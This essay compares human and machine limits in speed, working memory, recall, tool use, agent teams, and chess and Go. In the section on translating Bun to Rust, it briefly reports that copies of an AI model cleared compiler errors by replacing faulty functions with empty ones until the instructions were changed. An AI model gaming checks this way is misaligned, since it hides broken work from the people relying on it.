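Slow fingers don't explain the limit, because people also take in information slowly. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study a scrambled cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. A recent record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in less than 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. From a laboratory experiment, Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated that people can select and prioritise only 3 to 4 bits of information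 a second (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, 2016).

Ten is a rough figure, though. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, for 14 joint groups with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This overstates the information needed for control, because it treats every position as a fresh choice. An elbow's position now largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later, just as "happy birthd" determines the next letters. But Sauerbrei is surely right that the body handles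 more than 10 bits a second, and he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks.

A more important limitation is that the estimate measures how fast information gets into or out of a person, not how much thinking happens in between. A chess grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second, even though she is thinking hard.

The grandmaster is also limited to considering possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that people do the same in other kinds of thinking, although the eye and the early visual parts of the brain process thousands of things in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why.

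### How fast are machines?

*GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Opper, a company that offers access to AI models, lists Astra's output speed as 77 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 58 words a second, nearly 30 times the speed of the advanced typist.

A user may not notice this big lead, because Astra writes one token after another and a model of this kind may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. At 77 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take more than two minutes. Operating ordinary software is even slower. In simulations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

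Programs built for one narrow job can be much faster than people. Zheng and Meister note that programs may play the strategy game StarCraft against people in tournaments only if they are slowed to a human rate of action. In general reasoning, a single copy of a language model is tens of times faster than a person, so it is still limited in speed, though less than a person is. A company can also run many copies at once, which lets the model follow more than one train of thought.

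### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large job of this kind. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) catches many memory errors that Zig's doesn't.

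He finished the translation in 11 days using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the translated code passed all of Bun's existing tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner discussed translation rules with the model for about three hours, tried them on three files, and then ran about 50 automated workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of the model wrote code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. He ran up to four workflows at a time with 16 copies each, or about 64 copies in total.

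The first full draft didn't work at all, and the compiler later found about 16,000 errors in it. At one point, copies of the model removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

His token counts give a rough estimate of the speed. Excluding text the system had already processed and stored, the copies read 5.9 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or about 6,200 read and 730 written per second. Even if all 64 copies worked the whole time, each read nearly 100 tokens a second, about 17 times as fast as a person reading 250 words a minute.

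However, the time saved may have come mostly from running many copies day and night, which is an advantage of scale more than of speed. Three engineers each working 1,800 hours a year would have spent 5,400 hours on the job. If an average of 21 copies were busy around the clock for 11 days, they spent 5,544 hours on it.

This is Sumner's own account, and he has an interest in it because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Nobody has tested his estimate of a year. Some outside evidence suggests that the new code works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the translated Bun is in everyday use. Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the translation broke something that had worked, all of which his team has fixed.

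The job also suited machines unusually well. Unlike someone designing a new product, they had a complete original to copy and more than a million automatic checks to detect their errors.

### How many things can a person hold in mind?

The best-known figure for short-term memory comes from the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can usually repeat about seven items, such as digits or words, after hearing them once. He also noticed that the amount of information in each item makes surprisingly little difference. A decimal digit carries more than three times as much information as a binary digit, but people can repeat almost as many decimal digits as binary ones.

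Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that a person already knows as a unit. The sequence 106617891945 is hard to remember as 12 digits but easy as three famous years, 1066, 1789 and 1945.

In 2001 another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, argued that the real limit is about four chunks. People who repeat seven digits have usually rehearsed them silently or grouped some of them. When an experiment prevents both, most people remember only three to five items.

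Experts get around the limit on working memory by learning larger chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

A few years later, Chase and two colleagues trained a student to repeat longer and longer strings of digits. After more than 200 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear the digits as running times, so 3492 became "3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a world-record mile". When the researchers switched to letters, his limit fell back to about six, because practice had given him new chunks without enlarging his working memory.

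The limit affects reasoning as well as memory. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people with training in statistics to interpret graphs in which several factors affected one another. A graph with three factors might show, for example, that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but only if the cakes are chocolate and have icing. People did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Towell's figure of about seven related variables may therefore be too high.

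### A million tokens in view

A language model's context window, the text it can attend to at once, is its nearest equivalent to working memory. Astra's holds a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. The model can draw on anything in the window as it writes each new token.

A model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily reason about all of them. Finding one fact hidden in a long text is easier than combining facts from many places. *Oolong* (Bertsch et al., 2025) tested the harder task by asking models to classify many pieces of text and then answer questions about the totals. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 percent on texts of 128,000 tokens, well within the length such models could accept.

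*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on texts of up to 28,000 tokens and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the task. The model found a hidden fact every time, and its accuracy at picking out the most common words fell only to 90 percent. But when it had to follow a value through six steps (as in "B equals A, C equals B"), its accuracy was already down to about 30 percent at 16,000 tokens. Much larger models exist, and there were only 30 trials at each length, but a difference this big is unlikely to be chance.

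Larger models do better, but many still get worse as texts get longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the longest texts from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the models' overall scores by an average of 24 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5 percent, while the worst model lost about 60 percent.

The losses also varied by task. GPT-5.2's score for finding items in a text fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the text was still 98 with the longest texts included. Some of these losses occurred because the testers cut out the middle of texts that were too long for a model's context window.

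Astra came out after these tests, and OpenAI reports a large improvement. In one test, the model has to reproduce one of eight very similar items from a long conversation, such as the third poem about penguins. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody could do this from memory after one reading. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and the test mainly measures retrieval. Opper lists Astra at 81 percent on a benchmark of reasoning over long texts. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the lower score is consistent with the earlier finding that reasoning is harder than retrieval.

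So machines have a much looser working memory limit than people, but they still have one. They can keep far more text in view than a person can, but they can reliably combine far fewer facts than they can look up. It is hard to say how many fewer, because these tests don't measure a model's equivalent of Cowan's four chunks.

Long jobs eventually fill even a context window of a million tokens. When that happened, earlier models relied on compaction, and OpenAI concedes that each round can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. When Astra works as a programming agent, it can now search its earlier windows and keep notes, for much the same reason people do.

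### How much do people remember?

People forget most of what they learn by heart unless they review it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how long he needed to relearn them. After an hour, relearning a list took more than half as long as learning it had, and after a month it took about four-fifths as long.

People also remember things that didn't happen. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read students lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". For about 40 percent of such lists, students wrote down a related word that wasn't on the list, in this case "sleep". In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32 percent of the people who had been asked about cars that "smashed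 into" each other said they had seen some, compared with 14 percent of those whose question said "hit".

These errors suggest that people partly rebuild a memory from fragments and general knowledge each time they recall it. Photographic memory would be an exception, but Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for it weak. Anyone who could memorise a page at a glance would easily win memory contests, but the winners take in only about 5 to 18 bits a second.

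Zheng and Meister use their estimate to limit how much anyone could remember. A person who memorised 10 bits every second, without sleeping, for 100 years would store just under 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. They admit information could also reach the brain unconsciously, but they know of no convincing account of how much.

### Do machines have perfect recall?

A computer file gives perfect recall, because an intact copy is identical to the original however old it is. A machine with access to files therefore escapes the human limit on storing exact information.

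A language model's knowledge from training is spread over its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they don't have room for an exact copy of the training text. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If this holds for large models, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, could memorise about 180 gigabytes. That is about 45 times Zheng and Meister's limit for a human lifetime, but less than 1 percent of the size of the model's training text. The model has to reconstruct the rest from general patterns, and like a person it sometimes produces something plausible but false.

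A model can also make mistakes when recalling text that is in its input. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested models on looking up a value in a long list, either immediately or after working through a maths problem. All the models did substantially worse at the lookup after the maths, although they still solved the problems well. Many of the errors were in copying. Even when the researchers supplied the correct label, models often made up the value that went with it.

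The researchers suspect that related material in the model's own reasoning interferes with copying, much like what happened to the students who remembered "sleep". Machines have a remedy that people lack. The researchers built a version that can only produce words from the text when quoting it, and this version did much better on long texts.

### Learning that lasts

People are still clearly better than machines at adding to what they know. A new employee who hears on Monday that a customer hates phone calls will probably remember it on Friday. After a year she will know thousands of such facts and have a feel for the job that she couldn't write down. She learns all this while working, without losing the skills she already had.

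A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn a great deal within a session, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it loses this knowledge when the context window is cleared, unless something saves it. Its developer can train it further, but a neural network trained on new material can lose much of what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

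Even when a model absorbs new facts, it can become less accurate about old ones. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave a model extra training on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. It learned the unfamiliar ones more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. Newer models may cope better, but products such as OpenAI's programming agent still rely on notes to carry knowledge from one context window to the next.

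Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's dislike of phone calls. They work less well for skills, such as riding a bicycle, which a person can't learn from another rider's notes. A long context window can hold the experience instead of a description, and GPT-5.2's high score for learning from examples suggests that this works for some tasks. But an agent that processes 100 tokens a second will fill a million-token window in less than three hours, whereas an employee can build on years of experience.

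Machines have one compensating advantage. If a company manages to train a model to do something new, it can give every copy that skill at once, whereas a hospital has to train each surgeon separately.

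## Can people gain the machines' advantages through tools and teamwork?

Premise 3 is that people can make up for a small working memory and unreliable recall by using external tools. History strongly supports this. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in Uranus's orbit to work out where an unknown planet must be. He relied on decades of other people's observations and on long calculations that nobody could have done in their head. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the day his letter arrived, within one degree of where he had predicted. People who lived 20,000 years earlier had much the same brains, but they couldn't have done this without writing, mathematics and a record of where Uranus had been.

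The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in a 1998 paper, *The Extended Mind*, arguing that some tools count as part of the mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, as long as he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

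Tools can also be faster than the brain. Clark and Chalmers cite research on Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by pressing a button takes about a third of a second, while imagining the rotation takes about a second.

Other philosophers, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. Premise 3 doesn't depend on who is right, since Otto gets to the museum either way. The dispute matters more if the tool is an AI, because counting the AI as part of its user's mind would make the user at least as capable as it by definition.

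### Five hundred variables and a notebook

A rough calculation shows how much it matters that, as Towell objects, a notebook doesn't let a person relate more things at once. Suppose a researcher has 500 measurements of each of 1,000 patients and wants to know which measurements rise and fall together. The number of pairs is

500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750.

If she can consider four measurements at once, about the limit of working memory, she can compare six pairs at a time. To cover all 124,750 pairs, she needs at least 20,792 groups of four, which take about 58 hours at 10 seconds each.

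A patient person could do that in a week and a half, and 58 people could do it in an hour. Larger patterns are much harder. The measurements form about 20.7 million groups of three, which would take one person at least 20 months without sleep. They form about 2.6 billion groups of four, which would take more than 800 years.

Some patterns don't show up at all when we look at too few things at once. Imagine a lamp with five switches that lights whenever an odd number of them are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any four doesn't help us guess whether the lamp is lit; we have to know all five.

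Towell's claim that such patterns are invisible to people even with perfect external storage is too strong. Someone who knows which switches matter can check them one at a time, writing down "odd" or "even" as she goes, without holding five things in mind. Alan Turing based his 1936 model of computation on a clerk who follows rules with pencil and paper. Given enough paper and time, such a clerk can carry out any calculation that a computer can. But a clerk who does one multiplication every 10 seconds would need more than 300,000 years to do a trillion.

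Software solves the problem of time. A laptop can compare all 124,750 pairs in less than a second, and statisticians had programs for this long before modern AI. Even if the five switches are hidden among 500, a mathematician with a laptop can find them from a little over 500 observations by treating each observation as an equation.

If the researcher with the patients accepts any link that would arise by chance only 5 percent of the time, about 6,200 pairs will pass even if none of the measurements are related. She still has to choose a stricter test and then judge which of the remaining links make medical sense.

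One way to tell how much of the thinking a person does when using a tool like this is to give the same tool to someone less able and see how much worse the result gets. Most people would not have located Neptune with pencil and paper, so Le Verrier deserves most of the credit. In the medical example, the program searches and the researcher judges the results. Almost anyone using a route planner gets the same route, so the phone does nearly all the work.

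### Protein shapes and "cloud laws"

Towell's main example of a problem too big for working memory is protein folding, where many parts affect one another at once. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, usually a few hundred, and its function depends on the shape it folds into.

With pre-AI tools, people learned protein shapes mostly by measuring them. Finding one with X-rays could take months or years, and by 2020 the public database held about 170,000 structures. That year AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

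People had some success at prediction too. In 2011, players of Foldit, an online puzzle game, took three weeks to produce a usable model of a monkey virus protein whose structure specialists had failed to work out for more than ten years. Few of the players had any training in biochemistry. But software helped them by scoring each fold, and they solved only one protein.

AlphaFold 2 works through a protein in many steps. It keeps a table of how each amino acid relates to every other, which covers 79,800 pairs for a chain of 400. It corrects the entry for each pair by comparing it with the entries that link the two to each other amino acid in the chain, because the distances between any three points have to form a triangle. It repeats this dozens of times. Turing's clerk could in principle do the same, but even one protein takes far more than a trillion multiplications. So AlphaFold can take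 in more relationships than a person largely because it can make an enormous number of small comparisons, and a notebook doesn't help a person make them faster.

A defender of premise 3 could answer that people solved protein folding by building AlphaFold. Its training data came from half a century of laboratory work, and biologists had already discovered that amino acids which mutate together often touch. This is a fair point about what a civilisation can do, but a biologist who types in a sequence today is using an AI and contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

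On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith calls patterns that are too diffuse for anyone to intuit or explain "cloud laws". His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it, with little success, and then language models learned to write like people, although nobody fully understands how. The example doesn't quite fit his definition, since every child learns to speak by intuition. Protein folding fits better, because nobody can intuit a protein's shape from its sequence. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and air turbulence may also obey cloud laws, but this is speculation, and some of them may be too chaotic to predict.

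But another example on Noahpinion supports Chollet. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith writes that nobody at Zeiss can explain how the company does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. So a group of people can sometimes exploit regularities that none of them understands.

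This kind of learning is slow, though. Chinese companies spent four decades developing the tricks that make them so good at refining rare earths. Smith expects that an AI with data from enough sensors could find such tricks much faster, even if it were no more intelligent than their employees.

### Does a person improve a strong machine?

If people use AI as a tool, the two together might do better than either alone. Chess once seemed to show this. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that how well a player worked with the computer mattered more than the strength of either.

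Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seems to add very little. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program. Nearly all games between top players now end in draws, so a player's judgement about the program's suggestions seldom changes the result.

The same thing happens outside chess. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The combinations did relatively well at creating things, such as text, but few experiments tested this.

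A competent person can make a better machine's results worse. Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. If a doctor corrects three of its ten mistakes but overrules five of its correct diagnoses, the total falls to 88. To help, she has to fix more diagnoses than she spoils, and this gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine makes only one mistake in 100, she helps only if she catches that mistake and doesn't overrule any correct diagnoses.

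Later studies also suggest that people struggle to get the full benefit of a capable machine. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and his colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used other sources. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users.

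Experts can gain a lot from AI when it fits into their work. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that reported results for about 106,000 women in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than radiologists without it and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added to what the AI could do alone.

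People still contribute to longer projects. Naam reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their coding scores had suggested they could handle alone. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to stay useful as managers who decide how to divide work among AI agents. He now writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that AI can learn to organise work too. One of his agents detected a wrong project number in an email he had written and drafted a correction.

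destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports research from NTT Research and Harvard in which clear human instructions improved the performance of groups of agents more than adding agents did. This suggests a larger role for people, but it doesn't contradict Mollick, because a group that can organise its own work may still need somebody to tell it clearly what to do.

### Teams of people and copies of a model

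People can also gain scale by working together, as the 58 people comparing measurements would, but communication becomes harder to manage as a team grows. Five hundred people form 124,750 pairs, just as 500 variables do, and any pair may need to talk. The software engineer Fred Brooks warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because of this extra communication.

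Copies of one model may find it easier to work together. The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that they can all understand what any one of them writes, because they have identical weights. A commenter replies that he sometimes can't understand code he wrote the night before. Identical copies may also share blind spots. The NTT and Harvard researchers found that groups of different models did better than groups of copies of a single model.

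A group can also be too large. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* (roughly, "Can there be too many AI agents?") describes a test in which each agent saw only part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that two coding agents sharing a job did worse than one agent doing all of it. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. This may be changing, as OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

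### More power, or only more speed?

If a thousand copies of a model can solve problems that no single copy could ever solve, people would need an equally large team to keep up. If the copies only finish sooner, a smaller team could eventually solve the same problems. Naam argued in October 2026 that the evidence mostly suggests the copies only finish sooner. He found that many forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume large returns from extra researchers. In one model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and in another, doubling the research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

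Naam thinks the true returns on hard problems are far smaller. If results grew with the square root of the number of agents, doubling the results would take four times as many agents. If they grew logarithmically, each tenfold increase in agents would add the same fixed amount. He believes the clearest experiments with larger teams show returns this low or lower, though he admits the data are limited.

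A piece of statistics shows why independent attempts bring such small returns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, consider many agents that attempt a task separately while a program scores them and keeps the best result. If scores follow a bell curve, then for large N

expected best of N attempts ≈ average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N).

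Suppose one agent scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected best score is then about 65 for ten agents, 75 for 100, 82 for 1,000 and 89 for 10,000. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds fewer points than going from one to ten.

Tests of real teams also show large gains from the first added agents. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when Anthropic increased the team from 1 agent to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

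OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but it may not have needed that many. Brown told an interviewer that he would give the use of many agents less than 10 percent of the credit, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't run that comparison, because it would be too expensive.

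However, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI agents gain more when they share discoveries. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 working separately, and five solved as many as 33. The teams also solved a game that no agent working alone had solved in any trial.

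Wang and colleagues found even clearer signs that teamwork makes agents more capable. They gave a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 long tasks such as writing fast code and formal proofs. The agents in each team had no manager and shared notes on a forum. On one task, formalising a difficult theorem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 on average, while the best of ten teams of ten scored about 55. They tested on only one task whether extra time could replace teamwork. Doubling a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while teams of ten averaged 79.

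Bigger teams were not always better, though. Ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. In a large team, agents copied one another's solutions and stopped exploring. Similarly, research on human groups has found that people who communicate constantly spread good ideas quickly but settle on one too early.

Other studies are less favourable to teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams beat single agents, but they cost much more and gained most on easy tasks. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that much of teams' advantage comes from using more computation. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave teams and single agents equal computation. According to VentureBeat's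 *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*, their work suggests that once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time, adding others tends to worsen results on tasks that don't divide easily.

The type of task may explain much of this disagreement. Both studies that found large gains used tasks in which agents could check their progress, so they could easily recognise a good discovery and pass it on. The Microsoft and Berkeley researchers leave open whether teams help as much when feedback is rare or subjective.

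Teams of agents, like teams of people, sometimes solve problems that individuals don't. According to Understanding AI, the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much faster a team gets as it grows. In his model, speed is proportional to the number of workers raised to a power λ, which would be 1 if workers never got in each other's way. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists' estimates for people. Copies of a model therefore don't seem to cooperate much better than people do.

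People can't match the number of copies a company can run of a model. Suppose 100 specialists work on a problem, and a company assigns 10,000 equally able copies to it. Together, the copies would progress 10 (100^0.5) to 25 (100^0.7) times as fast as the specialists, even if each copy thought no faster than a person. A job that would take the specialists 20 years would take the copies about ten months to two years, unless they had to wait for experiments. To keep up, the specialists would need 9,900 more equally able colleagues, and most fields can't train that many in a generation.

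## How far have machines passed people in games and mathematics?

Chess, Go and mathematics are good fields for testing how far the best people are from the limit of performance. They involve no luck or missing data, so every error is avoidable, and anyone can check who won a game. People have also worked hard at all three for centuries. If the best of them were near the limit, machines could have matched them but not far surpassed them.

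### Carlsen and a free chess program

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 800 points gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect about one point, from a single win or two draws.

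Magnus Carlsen was the highest-rated human player in December 2026, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, so the rating formula predicts that Carlsen would score only about 52 out of 100 against either of them. Stockfish, a free program, was rated 3627 in January's version, according to Computer Chess Index (2026). Taken at face value, its lead of 823 points means Carlsen would score less than one point in 100 games against it.

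But the two ratings come from separate scales, because people are rated on games against people and programs on games against programs. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction for games between programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same version of Stockfish 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for forms of chess with shuffled starting positions. Depending on which of the three program ratings we compare with Carlsen's, he would score one point in about 115, 370 or 1,670 games.

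Champions largely stopped playing programs on equal terms after 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program called Deep Fritz. Handicap games still give some idea of the gap. In 2016 Nakamura played four games against the program Komodo, with a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one.

Handicaps may understate what a machine can do, because most programs learn to play from equal positions. The forum post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers* compares such a program to a great footballer who trips because he tries to run normally with his legs tied. The post's writer suspects he would lose badly to a program trained to play with fewer pieces. Volunteers have since trained versions of the program Leela this way, and these versions have beaten grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) in fast games after giving up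 a knight.

Chess has a ceiling, as premise 1 requires. A commenter in the forum thread *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom* points out that ratings can't rise forever, because two nearly perfect players would draw all their games and neither could get 100 points ahead of the other. The commenter also notes that Magnus Carlsen's rating is closer to that of the chess engine Stockfish than to an average person's.

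Programs may now be getting close to this ceiling. At long time limits, Stockfish gained 166 points between November 2018 and September 2020 but only 139 in the next five years, by the Computer Chess Index's figures. It hasn't reached perfection, though. Version 19 gained up to 44 points over the previous version, according to the project's September announcement (Stockfish, 2026). When the two versions played pairs of games against each other, the new one won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

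### Perfect play with seven pieces

For positions with few pieces, we can compare people with perfection itself. An endgame tablebase lists the correct result of every possible position. Programmers build one by working backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player who has been mated.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every possible move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
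4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Computers have done this for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, which is more than 400 trillion positions.

The results corrected some old beliefs. From 1851, experts thought a player with a king and a knight could draw against a king and two bishops by setting up a certain defence. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops almost always win, though it can take 66 moves.

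Thompson had already shown that queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen, can be hard even for a grandmaster. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against a computer that defended perfectly. He had 50 moves, in a position that a perfect player wins in 31, and he failed. He then studied the ending and within weeks had improved enough to win from another position, though he needed all 50 moves.

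Some perfect chess play may be beyond anyone's understanding. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands one win, which takes more than 200 moves, no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

In 2016 Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used tablebases to study errors in a huge number of human games. They found that the difficulty of a position predicted mistakes better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock did. In some positions, stronger players made mistakes more often than weaker ones, presumably because a principle that usually helps misled them.

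No tablebase covers a full board, so analysts use strong programs to judge champions' other moves. Most of these moves weaken the player's position slightly or not at all, but some are serious blunders. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in his match against Deep Fritz. In the last game of the 2024 world championship, Ding Liren offered to exchange rooks in a drawn position and lost his title a few moves later.

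People have come much closer to perfection in checkers, a simpler game. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to the program Chinook. In 2007 Chinook's creators proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player who almost never lost can't have been far from the limit. This supports Towell's view that how far people are from the limit depends on the problem. Chess has far more positions than checkers, and Go has far more than chess.

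### What Go professionals believed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The weaker player can receive a head start of several stones. Before 2016, professionals liked to guess how many they would need against a perfect player, "the god of Go". Common answers ranged from two to four, a small gap given that a beginner may need nine or more. A few professionals were humbler, including the Japanese champion Hideyuki Fujisawa, who reportedly said that if the god of Go knew 100 things, he himself knew about six.

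In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win by at least that margin. The following winter, an improved version played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Later in 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

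The results of handicap games fit the professionals' guess better. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone head start and won. In 2019 Lee played two games with the same head start against the Korean program HanDol, winning one and losing the other. If those programs had been almost perfect, a guess of two to four stones would have been about right.

Superhuman Go programs can still lose. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15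 games without a computer's help during play. The researchers later trained programs to resist such attacks, but newly trained attacking programs beat those too.

So the best human players are at least two or three stones short of perfect play. The gap may be larger, because a program that loses to an amateur by misjudging a ring of stones does not play perfectly itself.

The record of professional play gives more reason to doubt experts' sense of where the limit is. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths (2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for more than 60 years. It rose after AlphaGo, and players began to try moves that nobody had played before. An observer in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that people had already reached the limit of human ability in Go.

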